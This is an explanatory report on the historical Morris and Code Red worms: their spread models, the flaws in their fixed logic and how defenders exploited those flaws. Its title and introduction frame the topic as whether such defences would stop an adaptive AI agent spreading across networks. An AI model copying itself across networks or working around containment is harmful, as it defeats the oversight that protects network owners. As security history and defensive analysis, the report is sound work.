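# Design flaws that stopped or limited computer worms, and whether they would stop adaptive AI agents

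## How worms spread and what it means to stop one

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a user's help. A virus attaches itself to a file and spreads only after a user does something, such as opening that file. The term "worm" came into computing in 1982, when Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox PARC, took it from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, describes their worms as harmless programs that did maintenance on the machines of a local network. The Morris worm of November 1988 was the first to cause widespread trouble. Paxson (2005) says in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* that it infected 6 to 10% of all computers on the Internet, and that thirteen years passed before another worm spread on that scale.

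Most of the evidence on how worms fail comes from four of them. The Morris worm (1988) kept reinfecting machines until they broke down. Code Red (2001) attacked one fixed numeric address. Slammer (2003) stayed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart erased it. WannaCry (2017) stopped running if a certain web domain responded.

Each of these flaws was part of the worm's fixed logic, the rules that its author wrote and that a released copy could not revise. Defenders benefited from that rigidity, sometimes through skill and sometimes through luck. An adaptive AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and changes its plan when a step fails, so it would not be rigid in the same way. It therefore matters how much of the past success against worms came from their fixed logic, and how much came from measures that would hinder any intruder. Answering that requires some understanding of how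 a worm spreads and a more exact definition of "stopped".

### How an outbreak grows

A worm needs a weakness that many computers share. A host is any computer that a worm can reach or infect, and the vulnerable pool is all the reachable hosts that still have the weakness the worm uses. A patch is a software update that removes the weakness, so every patched host leaves the pool. A worm's payload is whatever it does besides spreading, such as encrypting files or flooding a website with traffic. The most common payload is none at all or one that does not work, according to *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Such worms can still do harm, as the Morris worm and Slammer both did a good deal of it simply through the load they put on machines and networks.

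Code Red and Slammer found new victims by scanning, in which each copy of the worm picked network addresses at random, probed them, and copied itself to any vulnerable host it found. (The Morris worm instead read the names of other machines from lists on the hosts it had infected, because the Internet of 1988 was too sparse for guessing addresses.) The standard address format of the time allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so if N hosts are vulnerable, a random probe finds one with probability N/2^32. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts, roughly the number that Code Red infected, about one probe in 12,000 finds one. A worm can still spread at this rate because a computer can send several probes a second, and each newly infected computer sends its own.

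One equation, borrowed from the study of infectious disease, describes what follows:

dI/dt = b I (1 − I/N) − g I

Here I is the number of infected hosts, and N is the number of vulnerable hosts, including those already infected. The infection rate b is the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host finds per unit of time, and g is the rate at which people clean infected hosts. Together, the infected hosts find bI vulnerable hosts per unit of time. A share I/N of these already run the worm, so only the share 1 − I/N become new infections. Cleaning removes gI infections per unit of time.

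Chen, Gao and Kwiat, in *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, solve this equation and give an example with convenient numbers: 10,000 vulnerable hosts, one of them infected at the start, b = 5 and g = 1 per time step. With those values, the solution gives 54 infected hosts after one step, about 2,170 after two, 7,625 after three and 7,990 after four. At first nearly every hit lands on a healthy host, and the total multiplies by about fifty in one step. This is the exponential phase, in which growth is proportional to the number already infected. By the third step most hits land on hosts that already run the worm, so the total grows less than fourfold, and after that it barely changes.

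The number of infected hosts settles when new infections balance cleaning. This happens when b(1 − I/N) = g, which gives an infected share of 1 − g/b. In the example, that share is 1 − 1/5 = 80% of the pool, or 8,000 hosts. Individual machines are still being infected and cleaned, but the number infected holds steady. If g is larger than b, the formula gives a negative share, which means that people clean hosts faster than the worm infects them and the outbreak dies out.

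The final percentage of infected hosts can change considerably with the model's assumptions, although the curve keeps its shape. Chen and colleagues also ran the example through their own model, which advances in discrete steps, and infections settled at 4,750 hosts, or 47.5%. In their model, a host cannot infect others until its own infection is complete, and two probes that hit the same host in the same step count as one infection.

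### Cleaning a host and patching it

The equation assumes that a cleaned host is immediately vulnerable again, so the next probe that reaches it will reinfect it. That is a fair description of a computer whose owner removes the worm or restarts the machine without fixing the weakness. The term "reinfection" also covers a second infection of a host that still runs the worm.

Patching lowers N, the number of vulnerable hosts. This lowers the maximum number of hosts that a worm can infect. It also slows the worm's spread, because a random probe is less likely to find a victim when fewer hosts are vulnerable. Moore and colleagues give the infection rate of a random-scanning worm as b = rN/2^32, where r is the number of probes that each infected host sends per unit of time, so halving N halves b. The table applies this equation to the 10,000-host example with r held constant.

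| Situation | Vulnerable pool N | Infection rate b | Cleaning rate g | Infected hosts in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Owners clean twice as fast | 10,000 | 5 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Owners patch half the pool | 5,000 | 2.5 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Owners patch four fifths of the pool | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each patched host lowers the long-run number of infected hosts by one, until only 2,000 vulnerable hosts remain and the worm can no longer sustain itself. Those hosts still have the weakness, but an infected one no longer finds a new victim before its owner cleans it. Cleaning alone would have to run at five times the starting rate to stop the worm, which could return as soon as cleaning slowed.

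Code Red is a rough natural experiment because it broke out twice with the same code. It spread on July 19, 2001, stopped spreading at midnight, and started again on August 1. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the growth equation, without its cleaning term, to both outbreaks. In the early stages, each infected host found about 1.8 others per hour in July and about 0.7 in August. They inferred that the pool of vulnerable hosts had shrunk to a little under 40% of its earlier size. The inference rests on probes arriving at a single site, but the formula for b also predicts slower growth when fewer hosts are vulnerable.

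A host that has been cleared of a worm may still be vulnerable to it. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, object to models in which every cured computer becomes vulnerable again, because people who clean up after a worm usually close the hole as well. But they also note that rebooting a host infected with Code Red removed the worm and left the host vulnerable. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, report that the worm reinfected many hosts while their owners were trying to patch them. An outside observer stops seeing probes from a host whether it has been patched, rebooted or put behind a new filter, so a fall in worm traffic is weak evidence that fewer hosts are vulnerable.

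### Where the equation stops being useful

The equation describes an average outbreak with constant rates. Chance in the first few infections can make an outbreak faster or slower than that average. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable hosts on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile. The infection rate can also fall during an outbreak, because the worm's traffic clogs the network.

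These complications led researchers to disagree about how much defenders had slowed Code Red. Staniford and colleagues saw the July curve flatten some hours before midnight and concluded that the worm had found nearly all the servers it could. Zou and colleagues added patching, filtering and congestion to the model and concluded that these had already slowed the worm, which they estimated had infected only about 60% of the vulnerable servers online when the curve flattened. Their model also reproduces the drop in scanning during the last hours of the day, which the simpler model cannot. But they chose the parameters to match the data, so the good fit is only modest evidence for the 60% figure.

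Code Red stopped spreading at midnight because of a date rule in its code. Neither model could have predicted this, and Zou and colleagues say that someone has to read the worm's code to foresee such a stop. Fixed logic can thus end an outbreak even when defenders' estimates of b, g and N would still imply further growth.

### Four things that "stopped" can mean

*Internet Quarantine* sorts defences into prevention, which reduces the number of vulnerable hosts before an outbreak; treatment, which disinfects and patches hosts; and containment, which blocks traffic between infected and healthy hosts. These categories are useful for designing defences, but they combine cleaning with patching and leave out the payload. To judge what happened to each worm, this report instead uses four outcomes: ending new infections, limiting the payload's effects, cleaning infected hosts, and reducing the number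 of vulnerable hosts.

When new infections end, the worm gains no more hosts, and b in the equation drops to zero. Hosts that already run the worm still run it, and the weakness is still there. Firewalls and filters can end new infections in principle, but simulations by Moore and colleagues indicate that a containment system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all Internet paths to hold back a realistic worm. A kill switch, a condition in the code that stops the program when met, can end new infections without such a system, whether or not the worm's author intended it to.

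Blunting the payload reduces the damage a worm does, even if the worm keeps spreading. The equation has no term for this. Moore and Shannon judged Code Red's planned flood against the White House website trivially easy to disable, but the worm had by then infected more than 359,000 hosts. Slammer had no payload and did its harm through the volume of its scanning, but that harm could also be reduced without slowing the spread. Within an hour of its release, many sites were filtering out its traffic. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that these filters relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every susceptible host before the earliest filters went up.

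Clearing infected hosts means removing the running worm with a disinfection tool, a restart or a fresh installation. This raises g. The owner gets a working computer back, and there is one fewer source of probes. How long the benefit lasts depends on whether another infected host can still reach the machine and whether the weakness is still open.

Shrinking the vulnerable pool means patching hosts or otherwise putting the weakness out of the worm's reach. It is the most durable of the four outcomes because it works regardless of when the worm activates or what it attacks, and it also protects against any other program that uses the same weakness. But it is slow. Code Red spread in less than fourteen hours. Most hosts took sixteen days to remove the weakness it used, according to *Internet Quarantine*, and thousands still had it six weeks later.

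## The Morris worm's check for other copies and why it failed

The Morris worm, written by Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, had a routine for detecting other copies of itself so that each machine would run only one. The routine failed so often that copies piled up until some machines could do no other work.

The best evidence about the failure comes from people who took captured copies of the worm apart. Spafford (1989), writing from Purdue University, one of the infected sites, describes the program in *The Internet Worm*. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who belonged to the MIT group that reconstructed its source code, go through it routine by routine in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. Unlike Spafford, they call it a virus rather than a worm.

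The worm ran on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers with versions of Berkeley Unix. It could enter through a debugging option in the mail program sendmail, or through a memory error in finger, a service that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and took advantage of machines that trusted each other's users. Whichever way it entered, it compiled a small program on the target, fetched the rest of itself and started running. It looked for other copies only after that, so even when the check worked, a host that already ran the worm first had to use processor time to compile and start the new copy.

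### How one copy was meant to detect another

A port is a numbered channel through which a program accepts connections. One copy on each machine, the listener, was supposed to wait on port 23357, a number fixed in the code. Eichin and Rochlis reconstruct the exchange as follows:

1. The new copy tried to connect to port 23357 on its own machine. If it could not, it carried on as if it were alone and tried to become the listener.
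2. If it got a connection, the two copies exchanged fixed identifying numbers. The newcomer waited up to 300 seconds for the listener's number. If the number was wrong, it treated the listener as an impostor and kept running.
3. Each copy picked a random number and sent it to the other, with a limit of ten seconds for the reply.
4. Each copy added the two random numbers. If the sum was even, the newcomer set an internal variable called pleasequit. If it was odd, the listener set its own and gave up the port.
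5. The newcomer paused for five seconds and then tried to become the listener.

The exchange in effect picked one of the two copies at random to quit. If it had always worked, a new copy that ran the check would not have changed the number of copies on the machine. Later malware often leaves an infection marker, a lasting sign that a host already has a copy. The Morris worm instead relied on a prompt reply from a running copy. Only one copy at a time could hold the port and reply, so the check could not detect any others on the machine.

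### The one-in-seven exemption

A new copy had a one in seven chance of skipping this check for other copies. Spafford calls the copies that skipped it "immortal". He guesses that Morris wanted to defeat fake worms, which defenders might run on port 23357 to make real copies quit. A fake worm with the right identifying number could have done this by waiting for the new copy's random number and then sending back one that made the sum even.

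eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* says that court documents later supported this guess. It reports that Morris feared administrators would program their machines to claim falsely that they already had a copy. The article also gives the popular explanation of the overload, which is that the worm copied itself onto a machine every seventh time it received the answer "yes", and it calls this one-in-seven ratio a fatal design flaw. The reconstructed code worked a little differently, because an exempt copy never checked for other copies.

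Spafford partly agrees with the popular explanation. He thinks the exemption was probably the main cause of the overload, but he also describes faults in the check itself. Eichin and Rochlis list the exemption among the program's errors, but their main discussion of the failure is about timing and doesn't mention the exemption.

### Faults in the check itself

The check could fail when copies started at about the same time. If several reached a clean machine together, each found no listener and tried to become one. One succeeded, and the rest stopped trying to listen but kept running, so later checks could not detect them. If several reached a machine that already had a listener, the first might win the toss. The losing listener then closed its connections to the others, and they kept running too. Eichin and Rochlis say the copies usually had to arrive within 5 to 20 seconds of each other,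 which could easily happen when many copies were attacking the same few machines.

Heavy load made the check fail more often. A listening copy answered only during pauses in its own work, and both copies gave up if a number from the other came too late. A slow machine missed more of these deadlines, especially while it was compiling another new copy. Each copy that survived because of a failed check slowed the machine further and made the next failure more likely.

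A copy that lost the toss did not quit immediately. The pleasequit variable took effect only after the copy had collected its lists of hosts and users, tried the obvious passwords on every account, and then tried ten words from its built-in dictionary on all of them. Between rounds of guessing, it kept attacking other machines, so it could still spread. This delay also undermined an early proposal for defending against the worm. Someone suggested that sites define pleasequit in the system libraries the worm used when it installed itself, so that every new copy would start with the variable already set. Eichin and Rochlis report that this did almost nothing to stop the worm.

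The main loop also kept sending new copies to the same local machines. Each copy marked the hosts it had infected and then left them alone, but it kept those marks in its own memory, so every new copy built its own list and tried the same neighbours again. The copies on one machine also shuffled their lists differently, so they tended to attack different targets. Eichin and Rochlis think a machine with several copies may have spread the worm in proportion to the number of copies.

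After 12 hours on a machine, a copy deleted from its list the hosts that it had marked as infected or immune, and could then infect the same hosts again. This may have prolonged the outbreak, but it cannot explain the first night. The worm started at about 17:00 on 2 November, so no copy was 12 hours old before about 05:00 the next morning. By then several machines were already overloaded. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reports that the worm reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah at 23:49 and drove its load average to 100 within the next hour. (The load average is roughly the number of processes waiting for their turn to run. For a gateway, a machine that connects networks, it was usually below 10 at night.)

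### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much growth the exemption alone could cause and how much the other faults could add. Suppose every host on a local network already runs one copy of the worm, and each copy makes two successful infections an hour. If each copy adds a net k copies an hour, the number of copies grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/k hours, or about 0.693/k.

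If the check works perfectly apart from the exemption, six of every seven arriving copies cause one copy to exit, and the seventh increases the total by one. This gives k = 2 × 1/7 = 0.286, so the number of copies doubles every 2.4 hours. If the check never works, every arriving copy stays, so k = 2 and the number doubles about every 21 minutes. The table also includes a case in which the check detects every copy it should, but the losing copy keeps infecting other hosts for half an hour on average before it exits.

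| How the check behaves | Doubling time | Time until hosts average 30 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Works at once, apart from the one-in-seven exemption | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |
| The same, but losing copies run on for half an hour on average | 55 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| Never works | 21 minutes | 1.7 hours |

The popular explanation is therefore half right. With these numbers, the exemption alone would have swamped a network overnight, even if every other fault had been fixed. But the late exit alone more than doubles the growth rate. A check that never works makes growth seven times as fast at any infection rate.

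The speed of the collapse at Utah suggests that the other faults mattered a good deal. For the exemption alone to take the worm from one copy to 100 in an hour, each copy would have needed to make about 32 successful infections an hour. With no working check, each would have needed fewer than five. The comparison is rough because the load average also counted the compilers that new copies started, and neighbouring machines may have been infected earlier. Neither Spafford nor Eichin and Rochlis measured how many copies survived because of each fault.

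### How the overload exposed the worm

The Morris worm's failed check for other copies achieved none of the four outcomes this report uses to judge a worm's end, although people often say the worm defeated itself. The check did not end new infections, and it probably sped them up. It removed no copies and closed no holes. The worm had no payload for it to limit, and Spafford found no code that would explicitly damage a system. Most of the harm came from overloading computers. At Princeton, for example, the load average on the university's main computer reached 68 before the machine crashed.

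The overload made the worm conspicuous, and people then stopped it. Morris had tried to hide the program. It ran under the name sh, the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter, and deleted its files from disk. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a fresh process, so that no process built up a suspicious amount of running time. Eichin and Rochlis think that even a diligent system manager would probably have overlooked a large number of these short-lived processes. But at Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley discovered the worm soon after it arrived because they noticed an unusual load on a gateway.

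A working check would probably have delayed the worm's discovery, though nobody can say by how long. But the worm left other traces. Its probes of the telnet service, which handled remote logins, produced error messages in many system logs, and Cornell staff found unusual entries in their mail logs.

People who noticed the load did not always identify its cause. Spafford found Purdue's machines overloaded at 07:30 on 3 November, took it for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. At the MIT Media Lab, staff killed the strange processes on the first evening, saw the machines return to normal and went out to dinner. They worked out only afterwards that a virus was coming in by mail. The MIT Statistics Center spent part of Thursday trying to remove the worm, but its machines kept reinfecting each other.

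### The response from 2 to 4 November 1988

The table follows Spafford's chronology, except for the 22:18 entry, which comes from Eichin and Rochlis. Times are in US Eastern Standard Time, and the two accounts differ by a few minutes on some events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November, about 17:00 | The worm runs on a machine at Cornell, either as a last test or as the release itself |
| 22:04 | It reaches a Berkeley gateway, where staff soon notice the load |
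| 23:40 | Berkeley researchers identify two of its routes, sendmail and trusted logins |
| 3 November, 03:34 | Andy Sudduth of Harvard posts an anonymous warning with three countermeasures |
| 05:54 | Keith Bostic of Berkeley sends out a warning and a first fix for sendmail |
| 11:30 | The Defense Communications Agency closes the mail links between Milnet, a military network, and the Arpanet |
| 14:50 | Purdue staff find that machines with the sendmail fix have caught the worm again |
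| 18:00 to 19:00 | People at Purdue and MIT work out the attack on finger |
| 21:20 | Purdue staff confirm a simple block, and Spafford posts it |
| 22:18 | Bostic posts a corrected version of the finger program |
| 4 November, 05:00 to 09:00 | The MIT and Berkeley groups finish reconstructing the source code |
| 11:00 | The mail links between the two networks reopen |
| 17:20 | Bostic posts the final fixes for sendmail and finger |

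Bostic's first message recommended two steps, one of which was to disable the debugging command in sendmail. This blocked one of the worm's routes into a machine, but Purdue discovered that afternoon that it had others. The first version of the fix stopped this worm's sendmail attack, but anyone who sent sendmail an empty command line could still switch on the debugging mode. Bostic corrected this a few hours later.

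He also recommended renaming the C compiler and the linker, the programs that turn source code into a running program. The worm had to call both by their usual names on every machine it entered, so renaming them stopped it however it got in, including through the finger attack, which Berkeley had not yet identified. Eichin and Rochlis judge this step drastic and somewhat inconvenient, but effective.

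In an even simpler block found at Purdue, an administrator created a directory named sh inside /usr/tmp, the directory for temporary files in which the worm assembled itself. Spafford prints the commands that the worm sent to each new victim, which first deleted any file called sh in that directory and then checked whether such a file was still there. If it was, the worm would build its new copy under a random name; otherwise it would use the name sh. Morris had planned for a file that the worm could not delete, but not for a directory. The delete command did not remove directories, and the check looked only for ordinary files. The worm therefore used the name sh, and the linker could not write the program because a directory already had that name.

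This prevented new infections without any change to system programs. It did not remove copies already running or close any of the holes, and failed attempts still used processor time on the attacked machine. The worm could have got past it by using a different file name, and it had code for choosing one, but the faulty test kept that code from running. Lasting protection came from repairing sendmail and finger and replacing weak passwords. Eichin and Rochlis rate each of these measures as effective only in combination with the others, because the worm could get in through any hole left open.

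### The harm done by cutting off mail

When administrators learned that the worm was arriving through sendmail, many shut down their mail service. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm could still enter through finger or with a guessed password, and the sites could no longer receive emailed instructions for stopping it. Some sites also relayed mail for others, so their shutdown cut off mail to machines that had not chosen to disconnect.

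Warnings about the worm spread slowly. After Morris telephoned him, Sudduth posted a message at 03:34 on Thursday that covered the holes in sendmail and finger, as well as the remote execution service that the worm used with guessed passwords. Berkeley's first analysis of the finger attack came more than four hours later, and its discoverer mailed it to colleagues who did not read it for over 12 hours. According to the routing record that Eichin and Rochlis print, Sudduth's message reached MIT's Project Athena at 05:59 on Saturday after nearly two days at a single relay, although their text puts that delay at 20 hours. They think the relay was off the network for most of the crisis, while Spafford blames the load on machines and networks. Spafford's own first warning, sent at 08:18 on Thursday, took until 21:00 to reach the University of Maryland.

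Eichin and Rochlis rate complete disconnection from the network as very effective at stopping the worm, and the Media Lab chose it because losing computing time hurt more than losing the connection. But a disconnected site could not receive fixes or report what it had found. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, so they could exchange reconstructed code during the outbreak. Most machines were back on the network by 8 November, but Spafford reports that some sites were still disconnected more than three weeks after the attack. Monitors recorded the last infection attempts in early December.

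### How many machines the worm infected

The often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a television interview on the evening of 3 November. James Bruce and Jeffrey Schiller of MIT said the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% a "pure guess". Journalists applied it to all 60,000 hosts, and some reported the resulting 6,000 as a minimum.

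Spafford's 1991 account puts the share of machines infected at less than 5%, which would be fewer than 3,000. His 2003 paper, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10%, and attributes it only to "some estimates". Paxson later gave a range of 6 to 10%. Reports from single sites do not show which estimate is right. Paul Flaherty of Stanford wrote that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, of which there were about 2,500, so well over a thousand would have been infected there.

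These percentages are shares of all the machines on the Internet, most of which could not run the worm. The worm must have infected a larger share of the vulnerable machines, but none of these estimates gives that share.

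## Code Red's fixed target address, calendar and random seed

Code Red infected computers running IIS, Microsoft's web server software, through a weakness that the security company eEye Digital Security published on 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The worm appeared on 12 July, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*, a case study by the network research group CAIDA. Version 2, which differed from version 1 by about 13 bytes, followed on 19 July and caused nearly all the infections.

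Code Red always attacked the same numeric address, which let the White House escape the attack. It chose what to do by the day of the month, and this calendar halted its spread for twelve days. In version 1, every copy searched for victims through the same lists of addresses, which kept that version small until someone corrected the fault.

### The target address

A browser normally looks up a website's name to find the numeric address of its server. Code Red skipped the lookup and used an address written into its code, 198.137.240.91, which belonged to a White House web server.

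*Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm* (Maiffret, 2001) describes the attack that Maiffret and his eEye colleague Ryan Permeh found when they analysed version 1. The worm ran as 100 threads, parts of a program that work side by side. In the attack phase, each thread tried to connect to the web port at the fixed target address. If it connected, it sent 98,304 bytes, one at a time, slept for about four and a half hours and began again. With 359,000 infected hosts, one full round would have meant about 36 million connections and 3.5 terabytes of data. Most hosts would have started at about the same moment.

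The White House moved its site from 198.137.240.91 to 198.137.240.92, as GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* reports. That evening, Russell (2001) reported on the security mailing list Bugtraq that the site's name now led only to the new address, and that the site's network provider, apparently BBN, had blocked the old address at its connections to other networks. He presumed that the name had previously alternated between two servers, in which case the White House only needed to stop using one of them.

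Woodfield (2001), on a mailing list for network operators, called the solution "disgustingly simple". Because no server answered at the old address, the worm's threads could not connect and sent no flood. The provider's block discarded the connection attempts before they reached the White House's own links.

Avoiding the attack by changing the address would have been harder if the worm had looked up the target's domain name, because the lookup would have led it to the new address. The worm's test for a live server also helped, although it may have been just the ordinary step of opening a connection before sending data. A worm that sent packets without waiting for an answer would have flooded the old address anyway, and the provider would have had to keep discarding the traffic.

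The available evidence suggests the defence worked. Russell could still reach the site an hour and a half after the attack was due to start. Four hours later, Paxson (2001) reported seeing little traffic to the old or new address at the several locations where he had been tracing it.

The defenders could prepare because they could read the worm's instructions before the attack began. Maiffret posted the full analysis, including the address, at 05:40 UTC on 19 July, about four hours before version 2 appeared and eighteen before the attack. Permeh and Maiffret had misread the number 20 in the code as an hour of the day instead of a day of the month, but they got the address right, which the defence depended on.

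Version 2 kept version 1's target address, so a defence based on version 1 worked against both. The worm's author could not redirect copies that were already running because, as Gibson (2001) notes in *The Register, Vmyths & My Code Red Advisory*, the worm had no means of outside control. This also made it harder for defenders to stop the worm, because there was no control server to shut down.

The address change weakened only the payload, and the worm's continued spread still caused problems. CERT/CC (2001), an incident-response coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that the worm's probes made some unpatched Cisco routers stop forwarding traffic. Rhodes (2001), in *Information Security*, told Congress that the Defense Department had reportedly shut its public websites briefly. Maiffret, in a message that Gibson reproduces, judged the spreading much worse than the failed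 attack.

Moore and Shannon warned, "We cannot expect such weaknesses in the design of future attacks." Woodfield also expected the next worm of this kind to have neither the fixed address nor the test for a live server.

### The calendar

Each copy of Code Red read the date from its host's clock, in universal time. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month, attacked the White House address from the 20th, and then stayed dormant until the end of the month. Moore, Shannon and Brown say the attack ran to the 28th, but CERT/CC and Gibson, who examined the code himself, give the 27th as its last day.

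At 00:00 UTC on 20 July, most copies of the worm stopped searching for machines to infect. Russell had been logging five to ten infection attempts an hour until they stopped about 15 minutes before midnight. Defenders had not caused this, as Maiffret (2001) explained to people who asked why the worm had slowed down.

The calendar therefore stopped new infections for a time, but only late in the outbreak. CAIDA first saw version 2 at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, so the worm had about fourteen hours to spread before the cutoff. Its growth was already slowing by then, although Moore and colleagues think it would have infected more hosts if it had continued. The window was short only because of the release date. If the author had released version 2 a week earlier, the same rule would have allowed it eight days.

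Defenders could also disable the worm on a machine by creating a file called notworm at the top of the C drive. A copy that found this file went dormant and did not try to infect other hosts. But defenders had to create the file on each machine, and an administrator who could do that could usually install the patch instead.

### How wrong clocks restarted the worm

CERT/CC said in its advisory of 26 July that analysts disagreed about what would happen when the month changed. It predicted that the worm would return on 1 August because some infected systems had the wrong date. Gibson gives the fullest account of how the wrong dates let the worm return.

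A copy on a host with a correct clock did not resume scanning on 1 August because its threads had entered an endless sleep. If every clock had been right, no copy would have been scanning when the new month began. But some hosts had clocks that showed a date before the 20th, so their copies kept scanning through the last days of July. Maiffret told Gibson that eEye had seen logs of about 2,000 of them.

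During those days the stray copies could still infect unpatched servers, but nearly every new copy read a correct date and went dormant immediately. Existing copies did not protect their hosts from being infected again. On 1 August, the same probes began producing copies that scanned.

Gibson argued that a single machine with a wrong clock could restart the outbreak, and Martin Lindner of CERT/CC agreed. The growth rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the August outbreak, 0.7 new victims an hour per infected host, supports them. At that rate, one host becomes 2,000 in about eleven hours (ln 2,000 divided by 0.7), so correcting all but one of the wrong clocks would have delayed the worm by less than half a day.

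By the end of 1 August, CAIDA had counted about 275,000 infected addresses. The outbreak grew fastest in the hour after 14:00 UTC, when 29,710 new addresses appeared, or about 500 a minute. In July the peak had been more than 2,000 a minute.

Moore and colleagues attribute the smaller total to patching, but estimates of how far the vulnerable pool had shrunk differ. The August count is 77% of the July count, whereas the growth rates that Staniford and colleagues fitted imply that the August pool was less than 40% of July's. CAIDA's survey of July's victims supports the smaller decline, since it found that about a third of them had been patched before the worm returned. Both estimates are uncertain because the August outbreak had a full day to run instead of fourteen hours, which could have raised its count, and filters or slower hosts could have reduced the growth rate without any patching.

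Code Red kept coming back in later months. An unrelated worm, CodeRedII, competed with it for the same servers at first, but Paxson shows that the original, still on its monthly cycle, returned after CodeRedII reached its own end date. The monthly pause helped only to the extent that people patched their servers during it.

### The shared lists in version 1

A computer's random number generator calculates each number from the one before, so the same starting value, called the seed, always gives the same sequence. Version 1 used such a generator to choose which addresses to probe.

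Maiffret (2001), in *CodeRed*, a message signed by Permeh, prints the calculation. Each thread's seed was its own number, counted from 1, multiplied by a constant. From then on, each address came from the previous one:

next address = (current address × A) + C

A and C are also constants, and the result wraps around so that it remains a valid address. The calculation doesn't depend on the host or the time. Thread 1 therefore tried the same addresses in the same order on every infected machine, and each of the other threads likewise had its own fixed list. The worm's copies had only a hundred lists to work through, however many hosts it infected.

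Each new copy started at the top of those lists and probed addresses that an older copy had already tried, where the hosts were infected, patched or absent. Unless it ran faster than the older copies, it never reached a new address. Because only the leading copy reached new addresses, the early rate of new infections in the growth equation is only about b instead of bI.

Moore and colleagues fitted a rate of 1.6 vulnerable hosts found per copy per hour to version 2. At that rate, the worm finds eight hosts in five hours if only one copy makes progress, and about 3,000 if every new copy searches separately.

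Version 1 spread further than this simple account predicts. At 1.6 hosts an hour, the leading copy would have found about 230 hosts in six days. But by 18 July, administrators had told eEye about probes from more than 12,000 hosts. CERT/CC's *"Code Red" Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001) reported more than 13,000 the next day, though that figure may include early victims of version 2.

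Several things could explain the gap. Some hosts ran the worm much faster than others and would have got further down the lists. In eEye's tests, copies sometimes kept starting new threads until the machine crashed. Each seed came from a thread's number, so threads beyond the usual hundred may have generated new lists. Staniford and colleagues describe the spread of version 1 as linear. The fault would lead to linear spread, but the actual outbreak was probably not strictly linear.

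The shared lists were bad for the hosts near the top. CERT/CC (2001) warned that because all copies of version 1 scanned the same addresses, machines at those addresses could suffer severe denial of service even if they were not infected. A vulnerable host on the lists was also likely to be reinfected soon after a restart, since every new copy began with the same addresses.

### Using the lists to count infections

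The lists helped researchers track infections. CAIDA monitored a block containing 1/256 of all Internet addresses, and its staff noticed that hosts infected with version 1 probed the same 23 addresses in it. All 23 came early in the worm's lists, so a newly infected host reached them within fifteen minutes. Moore and colleagues could then separate the worm's probes from other scanning and detect each new infection almost immediately.

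They checked this by writing their own copy of the generator and listing the first thousand addresses it produced for each thread, which gave the same 23. The first three hosts that probed CAIDA's network were not on any of these lists, so another copy of the worm was unlikely to have infected them. Moore and colleagues believe that whoever released the worm broke into these machines and planted it there. The machines appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, China, which left the location of the worm's author unknown.

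Version 2 removed this option because its hosts did not reliably contact any address except the old White House address. eEye had also been tracking infections with sensors at addresses early in the lists, but Permeh wrote that investigators would now have to combine logs from all over the world.

### Correcting one byte

Version 2 repaired the fixed seed by changing one byte. Version 1 already calculated a value from the clock but stored it where the address calculation did not use it. The changed byte made the worm store that value in the variable that held the address. Each new address then depended on the second and millisecond at which the worm chose it, so copies on different hosts targeted different sequences of addresses.

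The revised worm kept the same seeds but added the time at every step, though most accounts describe this as a change from a fixed seed to a random one. Changes to twelve other bytes turned off the defacement of web pages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses probed | The same hundred lists on every host | Different on each host, because they depend on the time |
| Defacement of web pages | On US English systems | None |
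| Weakness, target address and calendar | IIS flaw, 198.137.240.91, monthly cycle | The same |
| Time to spread before 20 July | More than a week | About 14 hours |
| Infected hosts | More than 12,000 reported by 18 July | More than 359,000 |

The two versions provide close to a controlled comparison of one flaw, because they used the same weakness about a week apart. Version 2 infected hosts roughly 300 times as fast, based on the figures in the table, but the count for version 1 comes from administrators' reports and is probably too low.

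The published accounts disagree about what else changed in version 2. Moore and colleagues say the two versions differ only in the generator and that version 2 still defaced some pages. Staniford and colleagues list the flood against the White House as new. Both accounts conflict with the disassembled code. Permeh and Maiffret had already found the flood in version 1, and Permeh's comparison shows the defacement disabled in version 2. CERT/CC also reports that version 2 left web pages unchanged.

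The defacement might have slowed a worm whose copies each searched on their own, because owners could see from an altered page that something was wrong, but it would not have kept the worm to a few thousand hosts. Version 1 waited two hours before changing any pages, and at 1.6 new victims an hour, such a copy would have infected about three other hosts by then. The other difference between the outbreaks worked against version 2, since owners had had another week to patch.

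It is unclear whether the original fault was deliberate. Staniford and colleagues call it an apparent bug. Permeh assumed that someone had switched off the better generator on purpose, and he mentioned an unproven theory that version 1 was meant to list vulnerable machines for version 2. The worm's author could have compiled that list by owning an address near the top of one of the worm's target lists and recording which machines probed it.

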